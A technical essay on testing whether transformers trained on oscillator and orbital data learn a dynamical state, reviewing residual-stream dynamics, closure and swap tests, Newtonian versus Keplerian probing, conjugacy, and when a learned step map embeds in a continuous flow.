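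In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed each layer's exact Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of its output with respect to its input. In Llama, the early layers mainly rotate small changes to their input, while the late layers' Jacobians are closer to symmetric matrices, which stretch and shrink without rotating. A score that is 1 for a symmetric matrix and about 0.016 for a pure rotation rose from 0.04 at layer 2 to 0.70 at layer 29. An untrained copy of another model, OLMo 3 7B, lacked most of the early rotation, so training must have produced most of it.

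They also report that about 98 percent of the eigenvalues come in complex pairs, which indicate rotation. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because about 99 percent of the eigenvalues would be complex in a matrix of the same size made of independent Gaussian random numbers.

The rule changes from layer to layer because every layer has its own weights. Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026), in *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*, write this out for the vectors H of all tokens together:

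H_{ℓ+1} = F_ℓ(H_ℓ).

The equation is exact, but F has an index, which makes the system non-autonomous. The conjugacy equation requires a single g for all steps, so it does not apply directly. Nishikawa and colleagues took a GPT-style model and, from a chosen layer onwards, switched off the attention that brings in context. The later this layer was, the less the predictions generally changed. Attention therefore seems to affect predictions mostly in the early layers, which is another way the layers differ.

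One can fit a single map to all the layers anyway. Kayal and Dashti (2026), in *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, fitted a linear map of this kind to Qwen2.5-3B for each of 57 exam subjects. The maps predicted the next layer's vector with an average error of 18.4 percent. On the five subjects where they compared the maps with a guess that the vector stays the same from one layer to the next, the error was 19.0 percent for the maps and 24.5 percent for the guess. Most of the maps' accuracy therefore comes from the similarity of neighbouring layers.

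The same caution applies to their R² of about 0.99 for the middle layers. They define R² as one minus the squared error, so even an error of 24.5 percent gives an R² of 0.94. For the first step, from the embedding to the first layer's output, R² was −0.04.

Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, compared separate maps for each layer with one map for all layers. They treated the output of attention as an outside input u, so that the token's vector follows x_{ℓ+1} = F(x_ℓ, u_ℓ). On transitions that they had held out from the fit, the relative errors were:

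| Model | One map per layer | One map for all layers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.263 | 0.433 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.326 | 0.417 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.244 | 0.291 |

The size of the vectors also changed with depth. In GPT-2 small, it grew by a factor of 4.3 across the analysed layers, so the layers operate on different ranges of values.

The network computes attention from the same residual stream, so attention is not really an outside input. Dhor and Chen found that some direction of u was nearly a function of x, with a correlation between 0.82 and 0.96 depending on the model. When they removed the part of u that x could predict, the eigenvalues of the fitted map changed five to nine times as much as they differed between two halves of the data. The eigenvalues therefore depended heavily on what they counted as input. This problem is worse when the input is a planet's next position.

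Even a perfect map from each layer to the next would not be the planet's step map, because all twelve layers run within a single prediction. The sequence also ends at the twelfth layer, and a layer is not a fixed unit of physical time. If an experimenter samples the spring twelve times per swing instead of six, its phase advances by 30 degrees per token instead of 60, but the number of layers stays the same. A network could in principle use its layers as small time steps within one sampling interval, but showing this would require comparing each layer with the physical state at an intermediate time.

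### Tokens as time

The horizontal direction does follow the planet's motion, since each new token is a new observation. Here too, the existing methods come from work on language models or artificial formal languages, not physics.

Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, recorded the final-layer vector at the end of each sentence while eight language models reasoned through problems, which gave about 40,000 transitions from one sentence to the next. A single linear map predicted the next vector with an R² of 0.51. Because the errors fell into clusters, Carson and Reisizadeh then fitted a switching model that jumps randomly between four regimes, each with its own linear map and noise. The maps acted on 40 directions that contained about half of the variance, and R² rose to 0.68.

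This model does not receive the next sentence as input, so the choice of words appears as noise. Planetary motion involves no such choice, so a good map for a planetary transformer should leave much less unexplained. The regimes may be distinct phases of reasoning, as Carson and Reisizadeh propose, or they may partly be a proxy for earlier text that the last vector does not contain.

Barenholtz (2026), in *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs*, used a simpler method. At each word, he fitted a straight line to GPT-2's vectors for the previous three words and extended it by one step. People read more slowly at words where the actual vector was far from the line, even after he accounted for how improbable the word was. This is evidence of short-term continuity in the vectors, but the line is not a step map because it has to be refitted at every word.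 A straight line also predicts curved motion poorly. After positions 0, 1 and 1, the spring returns to 0, while the line predicts about 1.67.

Jaca and colleagues looked for chaos in text generated by a language model with 1.5 billion weights. They changed a prompt's embeddings very slightly and compared the resulting runs, with the model always choosing the most probable token. In about 90 percent of pairs, the two runs first produced identical tokens, and the distance between their vectors sometimes shrank. Then one token differed, and the runs separated abruptly. Exponential growth, the usual sign of chaos, fitted the distance curves poorly. A binned planetary model would probably behave the same way, because a small change doesn't affect the next input until it pushes a prediction into another bin.

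Jaca and colleagues then limited attention to a window of recent tokens. With windows of intermediate size, many pairs of runs never separated, because the altered prompt dropped out of the window before any token had changed. With large windows, the runs did separate after a delay, so the disturbance had survived in the older context while the newest tokens were identical. They conclude that a single hidden vector does not capture the model's state, and they measured distances over windows of 16 vectors instead.

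A different approach fits a machine with finitely many states. Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, trained small one-layer transformers on simple formal languages, such as the set of strings containing only ones. They divided the space of final activations into regions and treated each region as a state. To find the next state, the method extends a sequence by one symbol, runs the network on the whole sequence, and records the region in which the new activation falls. This is necessary because a transformer, unlike a recurrent network, has no update rule that can be applied directly to a point in the region. If two sequences in the same region need different states, the algorithm splits the region.

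For six languages, this method recovered the correct machine in 17 of 18 runs. On a seventh, which requires tracking whether the number of ones is odd or even, the transformers failed on sequences longer than those in training, and the extraction also failed. Adriaensen and Maene contrast their method with one by Zhang and colleagues, who first train a recurrent network to imitate the transformer and then extract a machine from that network, so the machine's states are those of the recurrent network rather than the transformer. The same objection applies to any surrogate model fitted only to a transformer's outputs.

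### Collecting data and fitting the map

For a transformer trained on physical trajectories, these methods suggest first running the network in driven mode on many trajectories and recording the activations at a chosen layer. Test data should come from separate trajectories. Neighbouring steps of one trajectory share nearly all their observations, so a random split of the steps would put near-copies in both the fitting and test sets. Dhor and Chen split their text by document for the same reason.

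A vector of 768 numbers is usually too large to model directly. The standard way to shrink it is principal component analysis, which keeps the directions with the largest variance, but these need not be the ones that matter for the dynamics. Suppose an activation contains the spring's position at full scale, its velocity at a hundredth of that scale and a large term that depends on the step number. The first two principal components will then be the position and the step number. Keeping only those two discards the velocity, which the step map needs in order to exist.

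Dhor and Chen found a related effect across layers. Principal components predicted the next layer much better than the modes of their fitted map did, but this advantage was only a quarter as large nine layers ahead. A safer choice is to keep the directions that best predict the model's outputs over several future steps, then check whether adding back the discarded ones improves the fit.

The next step is to fit U, with the next observation as input. On clean data this has no unique solution, because the present state of a deterministic system already determines the next observation. Take the network that copies the spring's last two positions, so that z = (a, b). For any number s, the map

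U(a, b, y) = (y + s(a − b − y), a)

fits every true trajectory perfectly, since y always equals a − b. With s = 0, the map copies the observation, as the network does. With s = 1, it ignores the observation and computes the spring's next position itself.

The difference matters in free-running mode, where the model's prediction replaces y. Suppose the network always predicts 0. With s = 0, the fitted map gives (0, a) and then (0, 0), which is what the network would do. With s = 1, it gives perfect spring motion, and the researcher would credit the network with physics that came from the training data.

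Separating the two requires inputs that vary independently of the state, a condition engineers call persistent excitation. One can add random disturbances to some of the observations, run the network on the disturbed sequences, and include these runs in the fit. Then only s = 0 remains. The disturbances should be small, since a network may behave quite differently on sequences unlike any in its training data.

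The fitted map should also be judged by how much it improves on two simple baselines. The first predicts z(t+1) from y(t+1) alone, which may capture much of it because a token's vector starts from the embedding of its own observation. The improvement over this baseline measures how much the previous activation adds. The second baseline assumes that the activation does not change.

### The closure test

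If z is a state, older activations add no information relevant to the update beyond what z(t) contains. The **closure test** checks this by refitting the map with z(t−1), z(t−2) and so on as extra inputs. If the error on held-out trajectories falls substantially, z(t) is missing information relevant to the update.

Suppose a network predicts the spring perfectly, but its final vector contains only the predicted position, so z(t) = x(t+1). In driven mode, the next observation is also x(t+1), so the map must compute z(t+1) = x(t+2) from x(t+1) alone. The best prediction is half of x(t+1), which gives an R² of 0.25. Adding the previous activation, z(t−1) = x(t), raises R² to 1 because x(t+2) = x(t+1) − x(t). The test therefore correctly shows that this final vector is not a state.

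A vector can pass the test for a trivial reason. If z(t) contains only the newest position, the map U(z, y) = y is exact, and older activations add nothing. But this vector isn't enough to predict the spring's next position. So the test must also cover the model's output. The vector z(t) must determine the model's prediction, and older activations must not improve on it. Next-Latent Prediction trains a network to meet the same two requirements.

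Testing only on clean trajectories can miss a failure. The last two positions of a clean trajectory determine all the others, so z = (x(t), x(t−1)) passes for the forgetting, contracting and expanding predictors. On disturbed trajectories, z passes only for the forgetting predictor, because the other two also use the oldest of the four positions.

An apparent failure can also be harmless. If dimension reduction has blurred z slightly, older activations help average out the blur, as repeated measurements do. This is probably the cause if the improvement is small and shrinks as one keeps more components. If the improvement persists however many components one keeps, the layer itself lacks some of the needed information.

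### Running the map for many steps

As with the companion network, U becomes a step map once the model's own prediction fills the place of the observation. If p(z) is the prediction that belongs to activation z, this map is

g(z) = U(z, p(z)).

The network's output layer supplies p at the final layer. At a middle layer, we have to fit p too, because the output of the remaining layers also depends on other tokens.

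Like the transformer itself, a fitted map can have small one-step errors and still get the long-run behaviour wrong. If a fitted map for the spring shrinks the amplitude by 1 percent per step, 37 percent of it is left after 100 steps, and every orbit converges to a point of rest. The true spring has no such attractor, so the fitted map is not conjugate to the true one. Problems of this kind cannot be detected from Kayal and Dashti's error of 18.4 percent, because they predicted every layer from the true previous one.

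These long runs should be compared with the transformer's own free run from the same start, not with the physical trajectory. If the transformer's predicted orbit slowly loses energy, a good map's orbit must lose energy at the same rate. If the map matches the planet's true motion where the transformer does not, that is a sign that the fit has learned from the data rather than from the network.

### The swap test

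A map can pass all of these tests even if the network never uses the activations it describes. For example, a layer might contain a perfect copy of position and velocity that no later layer uses. To find out whether an activation affects later predictions, a researcher has to change it. In a **swap test**, the researcher runs the model on two histories, a recipient and a donor, overwrites the recipient's activation with the donor's, and then lets the model continue from there. If the activation is the model's state, the recipient's predicted trajectory should match the donor's from that point on.

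In the earlier example, the network's first layer copies the last two positions. Here its output is their difference, which is the correct prediction. The recipient's history ends in 0, 1 and the donor's in 0, −1. The swap replaces the recipient's first-layer vector (1, 0) with the donor's (−1, 0).

| Run | Next six positions |
|---|---|
| Recipient, unchanged | 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1 |
| Donor | −1, 0, 1, 1, 0, −1 |
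| Recipient after the swap | −1, −2, −1, 1, 2, 1 |

The first prediction after the swap matches the donor's, but the second does not, so checking only the first would make the swap look successful. At the next token, the network reads the embedding of the last observed position, which the swap left unchanged at 1. It combines this with the new prediction to form (−1, 1), a state that belongs to neither history, and settles into a larger oscillation.

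This problem is worse in a deep transformer with a cache. Overwriting the last token's vector after layer ℓ changes that token's keys and values only in the layers above ℓ, and every earlier token keeps its old keys and values in all layers. Later tokens read the unchanged keys and values along with those computed from the inserted vector, so much of the recipient's history remains available and can pull the run back toward its original trajectory. A failed swap at one token therefore shows that this vector is not the whole state, though the network may still use it.

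Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) showed in *Future Lens* how much the surrounding prompt matters. They took the vector of one token in the language model GPT-J-6B and inserted it at the end of an unrelated prompt. They then tested whether the model would predict the words that were about to follow in the original text, such as "New York City". They supplied the original tokens as the text continued, so this was driven mode. With a prompt trained for this task, the model's predictions beyond the next token matched the original ones more than 48 percent of the time at the best layers, compared with 20 percent for a rule that uses only the preceding token.

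The same vectors were much less effective with four ordinary prompts, such as a request to hear more about something. If a vector were a complete state, the prompt around it would make no difference. The trained prompt may also have supplied some of the information, since Pal and colleagues optimized it on 10,000 examples.

A larger swap leaves less of the old history in place. In the spring example, replacing the last token's vectors at all layers, including its embedding, is enough because the network looks back only one token. The contracting predictor looks back three, so the swap would have to cover three tokens. Balcells and colleagues replaced the belief component at ten tokens in their language models. Replacing the entire cache and the latest prediction tests nothing, because the recipient then continues exactly like the donor whatever the network has learned. A swap is informative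 when it replaces only the few directions described by the fitted map, at as few tokens as possible, and the experimenter then follows the run well beyond the first prediction.

The result also depends on whether the software recomputes the whole window at every step. If it does, it discards the inserted vectors after predicting one number, and they can affect the rest of the run only through that number. To make the change last, the researcher has to insert the vectors again at each recomputation or alter the observations in the window.

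## Which variables serve as the state in models of oscillators and orbits

A map fitted to activations describes how they change, but not which physical variables they encode. Three groups of researchers have looked for these variables in transformers trained on oscillators and orbits. One group found the matrix that advances an oscillator by one step. Another found no sign that a planetary model generalizes from positions, velocities and masses. The third found either forces or ellipses in its model, depending on how many past positions the model could attend to.

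### The step matrix of an oscillator

Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, trained 25 small transformers on frictionless oscillators. At every step the network received position and velocity and had to predict the next pair. The networks had one to five layers, widths from 2 to 32 and a single attention head, and they were trained on 5,000 series of 65 steps. The frequency ω and the sampling interval Δt differed between series but stayed fixed within each one.

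The input therefore already contains the state of any oscillator whose frequency and sampling interval are known. The network has to infer the rule that advances it:

(x, v) → (x cos θ + (v/ω) sin θ, −ωx sin θ + v cos θ), with θ = ωΔt.

The four coefficients form a 2 × 2 step matrix. It equals the matrix exponential e^(AΔt), where A is the matrix in the oscillator's differential equation. Two observations usually reveal it. Energy conservation keeps ω²x² + v² constant, so

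ω² = (v₁² − v₀²) / (x₀² − x₁²),

and the change in phase between the two observations then gives θ.

A network could also use an approximate method. Linear multistep methods combine rates of change from several past steps and need the matrix AΔt. Taylor expansions need its powers, of which Kantamneni and colleagues mainly tested the cube. They looked for each matrix in four ways:

| Test | AΔt | (AΔt)³ | e^(AΔt) |
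|---|---|---|---|
| Best linear decoding from activations (R²) | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Correlation between decoding and prediction quality across models | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Largest share of activation variance that the matrix explains | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Models that beat guessing after the replacement | 11 of 25 | 11 of 25 | 18 of 25 |

The replacement in the last row is the causal test. The researchers used a fitted linear map to compute an activation from the matrix alone, then inserted it in place of the original. The new activation keeps only what the matrix supplies. "Guessing" means always predicting the dataset's average, which is easy to beat, but replacements based on e^(AΔt) also worked better than the others by an order of magnitude. In two of the models, they also computed the activation for a different Δt and checked whether the predictions changed to match. Replacements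 based on e^(AΔt) again worked best.

This is good evidence that many of the networks use stored information about the frequency and sampling interval, but weaker evidence that they use one particular matrix. Because θ lies between 0 and a full turn in the training data, the step matrix determines both θ and ω, and therefore AΔt, except when θ is exactly half a turn. All three matrices therefore contain the same information, and the linear tests rank them by how directly the activations express them. Kantamneni and colleagues also generated artificial activations from e^(AΔt) alone. The other two matrices scored about as well on these as on the real networks, so their scores on the real networks may be by-products of an encoding of e^(AΔt). The researchers do not rule out that the networks combine several methods.

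The matrix is also only part of the state. It stays constant throughout a series, while position and velocity change. A step map for the network has to include position and velocity too, and the replacement experiment does not test whether any activation carries them from one step to the next.

The evidence was much weaker for oscillators with friction. The best R² for e^(AΔt) fell to 0.54, and all three matrices together explained less than a quarter of the variance in the activations. Yet transformers trained only on underdamped oscillators, which swing as they die down, could also predict overdamped ones, which return to rest without swinging. Both kinds follow a linear step rule, so a network that infers this rule from the context could handle both. The low probe scores therefore don't show that the networks lacked a general rule.

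### Fine-tuning on functions of the Newtonian state

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) studied how a transformer model of planetary orbits generalizes from a few examples. The model had 109 million weights and was trained on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with up to ten planets. On new systems, its predictions reached an R² above 0.9999. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that repeats the previous position.

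A model that learns a new task from little data has to extrapolate, and how it does so shows which inputs it treats as alike. In Newtonian mechanics, the state of a planet and its star consists of their masses, relative position and relative velocity. If a model organizes orbits by this state, it should give nearly the same answer for two inputs with nearly the same state on any new task that depends smoothly on the state.

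To test this, Vafa and colleagues created 100 small tasks in which the correct output was a linear function of the six numbers in the Newtonian state. Each task had 100 labelled examples. They fine-tuned (continued training) a separate copy of the transformer on each task's examples, then compared its predictions on other inputs with those of an oracle, a simple model that received the true state. The predictions matched poorly, and the copies often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

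The researchers also fine-tuned the model to predict gravitational force, using labels for 1 percent of the points on our solar system's orbits, but it predicted the forces poorly. For a larger set of systems, they summarized the model's predictions of the force's strength with symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data. Five samples of systems produced five different formulas, including one proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and none resembled Newton's m₁m₂/r². The same procedure recovered Newton's law from an oracle's predictions every time.

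A light planet's orbit hardly depends on the planet's own mass, so a perfect predictor need not represent this mass and could not infer it from the trajectory. But this does not explain the model's poor force estimates in our solar system, because the researchers rescaled the forces on each orbit, which removes the effect of the planet's mass. A model trained on pairs of bodies with comparable masses also did badly.

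The choice of coordinates is a more serious problem. For systems with finitely many states, such as board games, the probe depends only on whether two inputs share a state, so renaming the states doesn't affect the result. The version for orbits does depend on the choice of coordinates, because its tasks are linear in position, velocity and mass. A network could instead store a complete state as the size and shape of each orbit and the planet's place along it. Position is a nonlinear function of these variables. On a circular orbit of radius a, for example, the planet's horizontal position is a·cos λ, where λ is its angle. A hundred examples may be too few to learn such functions, so the network could fail the probe even though it stores all the information about the state.

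Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, object to fine-tuning itself, because it changes the network under study. They repeated the orbital experiment and also tried a linear probe on the unchanged network. On 50 test sets outside the training range, the results for force were:

| Method | Correlation with true force | Average percentage error |
|---|---|---|
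| Linear probe on the raw inputs | 0.45 | 65.2 |
| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.91 | 24.5 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45.3 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 81.5 |

Fine-tuning mainly changed the middle and later layers. Among the neurons that changed most, the best correlations with speed and distance from the star dropped by about 0.15, but the best correlations with mass did not drop. Internò and colleagues attribute this to the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass.

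These results are compatible with those of Vafa and colleagues. The original network contained information about force, but fine-tuning on a small dataset did not build on it and partly erased it. Vafa and colleagues also point out that many variables may be readable from a network, and that probing can't show which of them the network uses. The fine-tuned copies are less relevant to a conjugacy test than the original network, which predicts the planets' motion. Their weights differ from the original's, so a failure in a copy may not reflect the original's dynamics.

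### The problem with bins

Liu and colleagues suspected that binned coordinates caused the missing force. Gravity depends on distance, so a network has to represent where its bins lie in space. If every bin is weighted equally, the R² of 0.86 for reading a coordinate from the embeddings of Vafa's model corresponds to a typical error of about 11 astronomical units.

To find out when a good map of space emerges, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers on sine waves. With V bins and D training tokens, the remaining error was roughly

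1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15.

Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. Widening the embeddings beyond about eight dimensions hardly helped. In another test, with embeddings as wide as those in Vafa's model, reducing the number of bins from 7,000 to 128 greatly improved the map.

This explains why the map was poor, but not why force was missing. Vafa's model predicts planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999, which it could not do if it located them only to within 11 astronomical units. It must therefore distinguish positions much more finely than the linear readout suggests, with the finer information either encoded nonlinearly in the embeddings or represented in later layers. Internò and colleagues read force from a deeper layer, which is consistent with this explanation.

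### Two positions or a hundred

Liu and colleagues then removed the bins and trained on continuous coordinates, using units in which the strength of the star's gravity, GM, is 1. The orbits were ellipses with a semi-major axis a (half the longest diameter) between 0.5 and 2. Their eccentricity, which is 0 for a circle and approaches 1 for a very elongated ellipse, was between 0 and 0.8. Each trajectory started at perihelion, the point closest to the star, and had 100 positions at intervals of 0.2.

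The researchers varied how many of these positions the transformer could read. Without noise, two positions and the time between them are enough to determine the orbit if all planets circle in the same direction. Each position supplies two numbers, the state has four, and no planet in the dataset completes a revolution within one interval.

For each trained network, linear probes searched a wide range of activations. They looked for the gravitational force and for the parameters of the ellipse, namely its semi-major and semi-minor axes and its eccentricity vector (also called the Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector), which points towards perihelion and has the eccentricity as its length. The best R² values were approximately:

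| Positions in the context | Force | Ellipse parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

Contexts of intermediate length gave intermediate results. Liu and colleagues conclude that a short context produces a "Newtonian" world model, which computes forces and uses them to calculate the planet's next position, while a long context produces a "Keplerian" one, which fits an ellipse to the planet's past positions and continues along it.

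Part of the result for two positions follows from accurate prediction alone. For a short interval Δt, the next position is

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + Δt²·F(t),

where F is the force per unit mass. On a circular orbit with a = 1, the terms left out amount to only about 0.3 percent of the force term. If an activation contains the last two positions and a good prediction of the next one, a linear probe can combine them to recover the force. The network need not have computed the force as a separate step. But this fails on the tightest orbits. With a = 0.5 and an eccentricity of 0.8, a planet passes perihelion at a distance of 0.1 and a speed of about 4.2. In a straight line it would travel 0.85 in one step, so the approximation is useless there. An R² of 0.999 across all orbits therefore probably reflects more than this shortcut.

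The preference for ellipses may come from the noisy training as much as from the length of the context. Adding noise during training made Liu and colleagues' continuous models more robust, and a standard deviation of 0.1 in each coordinate worked best. At this noise level, a velocity estimated from two positions has a standard error of 0.1 × √2 / 0.2 ≈ 0.7 in each direction, while a planet on a circular orbit with a = 1 moves at speed 1. The parameters of an ellipse stay constant along an orbit, so a network with a long context can estimate them by averaging many noisy positions. This fits the finding that longer contexts gave more accurate forecasts.

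### Why neither set of variables is a complete state

The force per unit mass on a planet depends only on its position, since F = −r/|r|³ when GM = 1, and one can calculate the position from the force. Decoding the force perfectly is therefore equivalent to decoding the position, and it gives no information about velocity. Two planets that pass through the same point in different directions feel the same force per unit mass but follow different trajectories.

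The ellipse parameters, by contrast, specify the whole orbit but not the planet's position on it. Because they stay constant, a network from which one can decode them is semiconjugate to a system in which every state is a fixed point, so the semiconjugacy provides no information about motion.

A network can continue an orbit with roughly the right radius but the wrong phase. In *Physics 2* (Liu, 2026), a transformer continued circular motion. The generated object moved correctly at first, but later it jumped between positions close to the circle.

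Experiments with extra training targets also separate the two. *From Kepler to Newton* left the training targets unchanged, but *Where Structure Enters a World Model* describes transformers also trained to predict angular momentum. When GM = 1, angular momentum equals √(a(1 − e²)), where e is the eccentricity, so it depends only on the ellipse. Over three training runs, the extra target cut the average squared position error in free-running forecasts from 1.08 to 0.14 square astronomical units. In an extended comparison, it helped in all five runs but beat a non-conserved control target in only three, so the benefit may not depend much on conservation.

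Another change in the same experiments was to train a model that already used coordinates relative to the star to predict how its own hidden vectors change. This reduced the position error from 0.20 to 0.14 but increased the drift in angular momentum from 0.45 to 0.73. Measuring how well a network preserves the conserved quantities is thus a poor substitute for testing its trajectories.

### The Newtonian and Keplerian descriptions are conjugate

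For bound, counterclockwise orbits in a plane, adding the missing variables makes both sets complete, provided the planet does not fall straight into the star. The Newtonian state then consists of position and velocity, and the Keplerian state consists of the semi-major axis, the eccentricity vector and an angle for the planet's place on the orbit. Each state has four numbers.

Take a planet at position (x, y) with velocity (v₁, v₂), and let R be its distance from the star. With GM = 1, its energy gives the semi-major axis, and its angular momentum L helps to give the eccentricity vector:

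a = 1 / (2/R − v₁² − v₂²)

L = x·v₂ − y·v₁

(e₁, e₂) = (L·v₂ − x/R, −L·v₁ − y/R).

The planet's actual angle is an inconvenient fourth number because the planet speeds up near the star. Astronomers instead use the mean longitude λ, which increases at a constant rate. To find it, stretch the ellipse across its short axis until it becomes a circle, and let E be the planet's angle on this circle as seen from the centre. Then

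λ = E − e₁ sin E + e₂ cos E.

This is a form of Kepler's equation. For an eccentricity below 1, the right-hand side always increases with E, so each λ corresponds to exactly one E. E, a and the eccentricity vector together determine the position and velocity. The translation h from Newtonian to Keplerian variables is therefore invertible, and it is smooth in both directions. It also works for circular orbits, which have no perihelion. On these orbits the eccentricity vector is zero and λ is the planet's actual angle.

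The Newtonian step map f applies gravity for 0.2 units of time and returns the new position and velocity. In Keplerian variables, the ellipse stays fixed and only λ changes. A full revolution takes 2π·a^(3/2), so the step map is

g(a, e₁, e₂, λ) = (a, e₁, e₂, λ + 0.2·a^(−3/2)),

where angles that differ by a full turn count as equal. At a = 1, the planet advances by 0.2 radians per step. For example, a planet at perihelion on an orbit with a = 1 and eccentricity 0.5 moves as follows:

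| | Position | Velocity | a | Eccentricity vector | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.5, 0) | (0, 1.732) | 1 | (0.5, 0) | 0 |
| After one step | (0.425, 0.329) | (−0.708, 1.490) | 1 | (0.5, 0) | 0.2 |

All four Newtonian numbers change, but only one Keplerian number does. Converting the new position and velocity with h gives the new Keplerian state, so h(f(s)) = g(h(s)) for every state s, and the two descriptions are conjugate. A conjugacy test therefore treats them as identical, although Liu and colleagues' probes distinguish them as two world models. Requiring h to be differentiable would not change this, because h and its inverse are both smooth.

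Because h translates between the Newtonian and Keplerian states, an activation that completely determines one also determines the other. But h is not linear, so a linear probe may find one set of variables much more easily than the other. With a long context, the R² for force was about 0.9, which leaves a typical error ten times as large as an R² of 0.999 does. The larger error could mean that the activation lacks information or stores it in a form that a linear function fits badly. A nonlinear probe could help decide between these explanations, but neither kind of probe would show which variables the network uses to make its next prediction.

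### Is conjugacy too coarse?

One can accept the equivalence and conclude that the Newtonian and Keplerian models have the same dynamics but compute them differently. There are often several ways to calculate the same function. Kantamneni and colleagues give the example of predicting y₂ from x₁, y₁ and x₂ when y = wx. A network can compute w = y₁/x₁ and multiply it by x₂, or compute x₂/x₁ and multiply it by y₁. Both methods are correct, but a probe for w would succeed only on the first, because w never appears in the second.

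Liu similarly argues in *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?* that a world model does not have to use Newtonian physics. People can predict the path of a ball without solving Newton's equations, perhaps by extending a parabola. Vafa and colleagues' definition also fits this view. They define a world model as a set of states and a rule that assigns each input to a state. The complete Newtonian and Keplerian variables divide the inputs in the same way, so they differ only in how they name the states.

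The opposing view is that a test of whether a network has discovered gravity should distinguish forces from ellipses. Conjugacy is indeed very permissive here. Suppose a network has learned the wrong relation between the size of an orbit and its period, so that λ advances by 0.2/a per step instead of 0.2·a^(−3/2). A planet at a = 4 then takes four times as long to complete an orbit as a planet at a = 1, when it should take eight times as long. This system is still conjugate to the true one over all bound orbits, because replacing a with a^(2/3) and leaving the other three numbers unchanged converts it into the true system.

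This translation sends an orbit with a = 4 to one with a ≈ 2.5, so requiring h to preserve the observed positions would rule it out. That requirement is sensible for a network trained to predict positions, but it does not separate Newton from Kepler, because their complete states give the same positions at every step. Restricting h to linear maps would separate them, but it would also separate a network that stores position in Cartesian coordinates from one that stores distance and angle.

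Liu and colleagues prefer the Newtonian model mainly because they expect it to generalize better to unfamiliar situations. They present this as speculation, but the two descriptions do differ beyond the training data. A planet at distance 1 needs a speed of about 1.41 to escape from the star. At a speed of 1.5, the formula for a gives −4 and there is no ellipse to continue, but Newton's law of force still applies.

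Generalization therefore depends partly on dynamics, and any comparison of two networks depends on which states it includes. Two networks can agree on every bound orbit and still respond differently to windows that no such orbit produces, as the three exact predictors of the spring do. A context of 100 positions allows far more such differences than a context of two, because it contains 200 numbers instead of four.

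A sudden push would help reveal which variables a network's predictions depend on. Suppose a planet moves on a circular orbit with a = 1, and a push halfway through the context raises its speed from 1 to 1.1. The new orbit has a ≈ 1.27 and a period of about 8.9 instead of 6.3. Without noise, two positions after the push are enough to predict the rest of the motion. A network that fits a single ellipse to the whole context would mix the two orbits and make errors until the older positions had dropped out of its window. If a long-context network switched to the new orbit immediately, its predictions would depend mainly on the recent positions, even if a probe could decode the ellipse almost perfectly.

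A researcher could examine the activations directly with a swap test, replacing only the part that encodes the eccentricity vector and checking whether the later predictions follow the new ellipse. Kantamneni and colleagues come closest to this experiment when they replace the step matrix, but that changes the parameters of the motion rather than the state that changes over time.

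## From a step map to a continuous flow

Newton's laws specify a planet's position at every moment, but a transformer yields at best a step map at the sampling interval. Comparing that map with a differential equation requires a flow whose trajectories pass through the map's successive states. Such a flow may not exist, or there may be many.

### When a step map belongs to a flow

If f is a flow's step map at interval T, then f must be invertible, because running the flow backwards for time T undoes f. It must also preserve orientation. Running the flow forwards for time T/2 gives a map r with r(r(s)) = f(s), and applying r twice preserves orientation even if r itself reverses it, as a mirror does. An invertible linear map preserves orientation exactly when its determinant is positive.

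The three exact predictors of the spring, which differ only on windows that no true trajectory produces, all fail this test. Their window maps have determinants (products of the eigenvalues) of 0 for the forgetting map, −0.25 for the contracting map and −1.21 for the expanding map. The forgetting map is not invertible and the other two reverse orientation, so none of them is a time step of a flow on the four-dimensional window space.

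The contracting map cannot be one step of a smooth flow because its eigenvalue of −0.5 makes one component of an error change sign at every step. A smooth flow could do this only by rotating the component through half a turn, which would require a second direction with the same eigenvalue, but the other extra eigenvalue is +0.5. Using every second window removes the obstacle, because both eigenvalues become 0.25. The obstacle is also absent on the plane of true trajectories, where all three maps are the spring's 60-degree rotation.

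A similar test works for a nonlinear transformer that reads one number per observation. Up to a sign, the determinant of the window map's derivative is the derivative of the prediction with respect to the oldest observation. The window map can belong to a smooth flow only if this derivative is negative everywhere when the window length is even, and positive everywhere when it is odd. In a long window, the oldest observation usually has little effect on the prediction, and nothing in training fixes the sign of that effect. So most transformers will probably fail this test on full windows, regardless of what physics they have learned.

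A step map can be invertible and preserve orientation and still belong to no flow. Suppose a state p first returns to itself after q steps of a flow's step map, with q greater than 1. Every state on the path along which the flow carries p then also returns after q steps. A map with an isolated cycle of two or more states therefore belongs to no flow. *A Necessary and Sufficient Condition for a Self-Diffeomorphism of a Smooth Manifold* (2021) gives an exact criterion for when a smooth invertible map on a closed space, such as a sphere, belongs to a flow. The map must have compatible roots of every order (a square root, a cube root and so on) that tend towards the map that changes nothing.

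*Analytic integrable systems* (2014) reports that maps belonging to flows are rare among smooth invertible maps, in a technical sense that Palis made precise. But *Local density of diffeomorphisms with large centralizers* (2007) describes a region of maps on closed surfaces in which an arbitrarily small change is enough to produce a map that belongs to a flow. A learned map always has some error, so it makes more sense to ask how far it is from a sample of a flow than whether it is exactly one.

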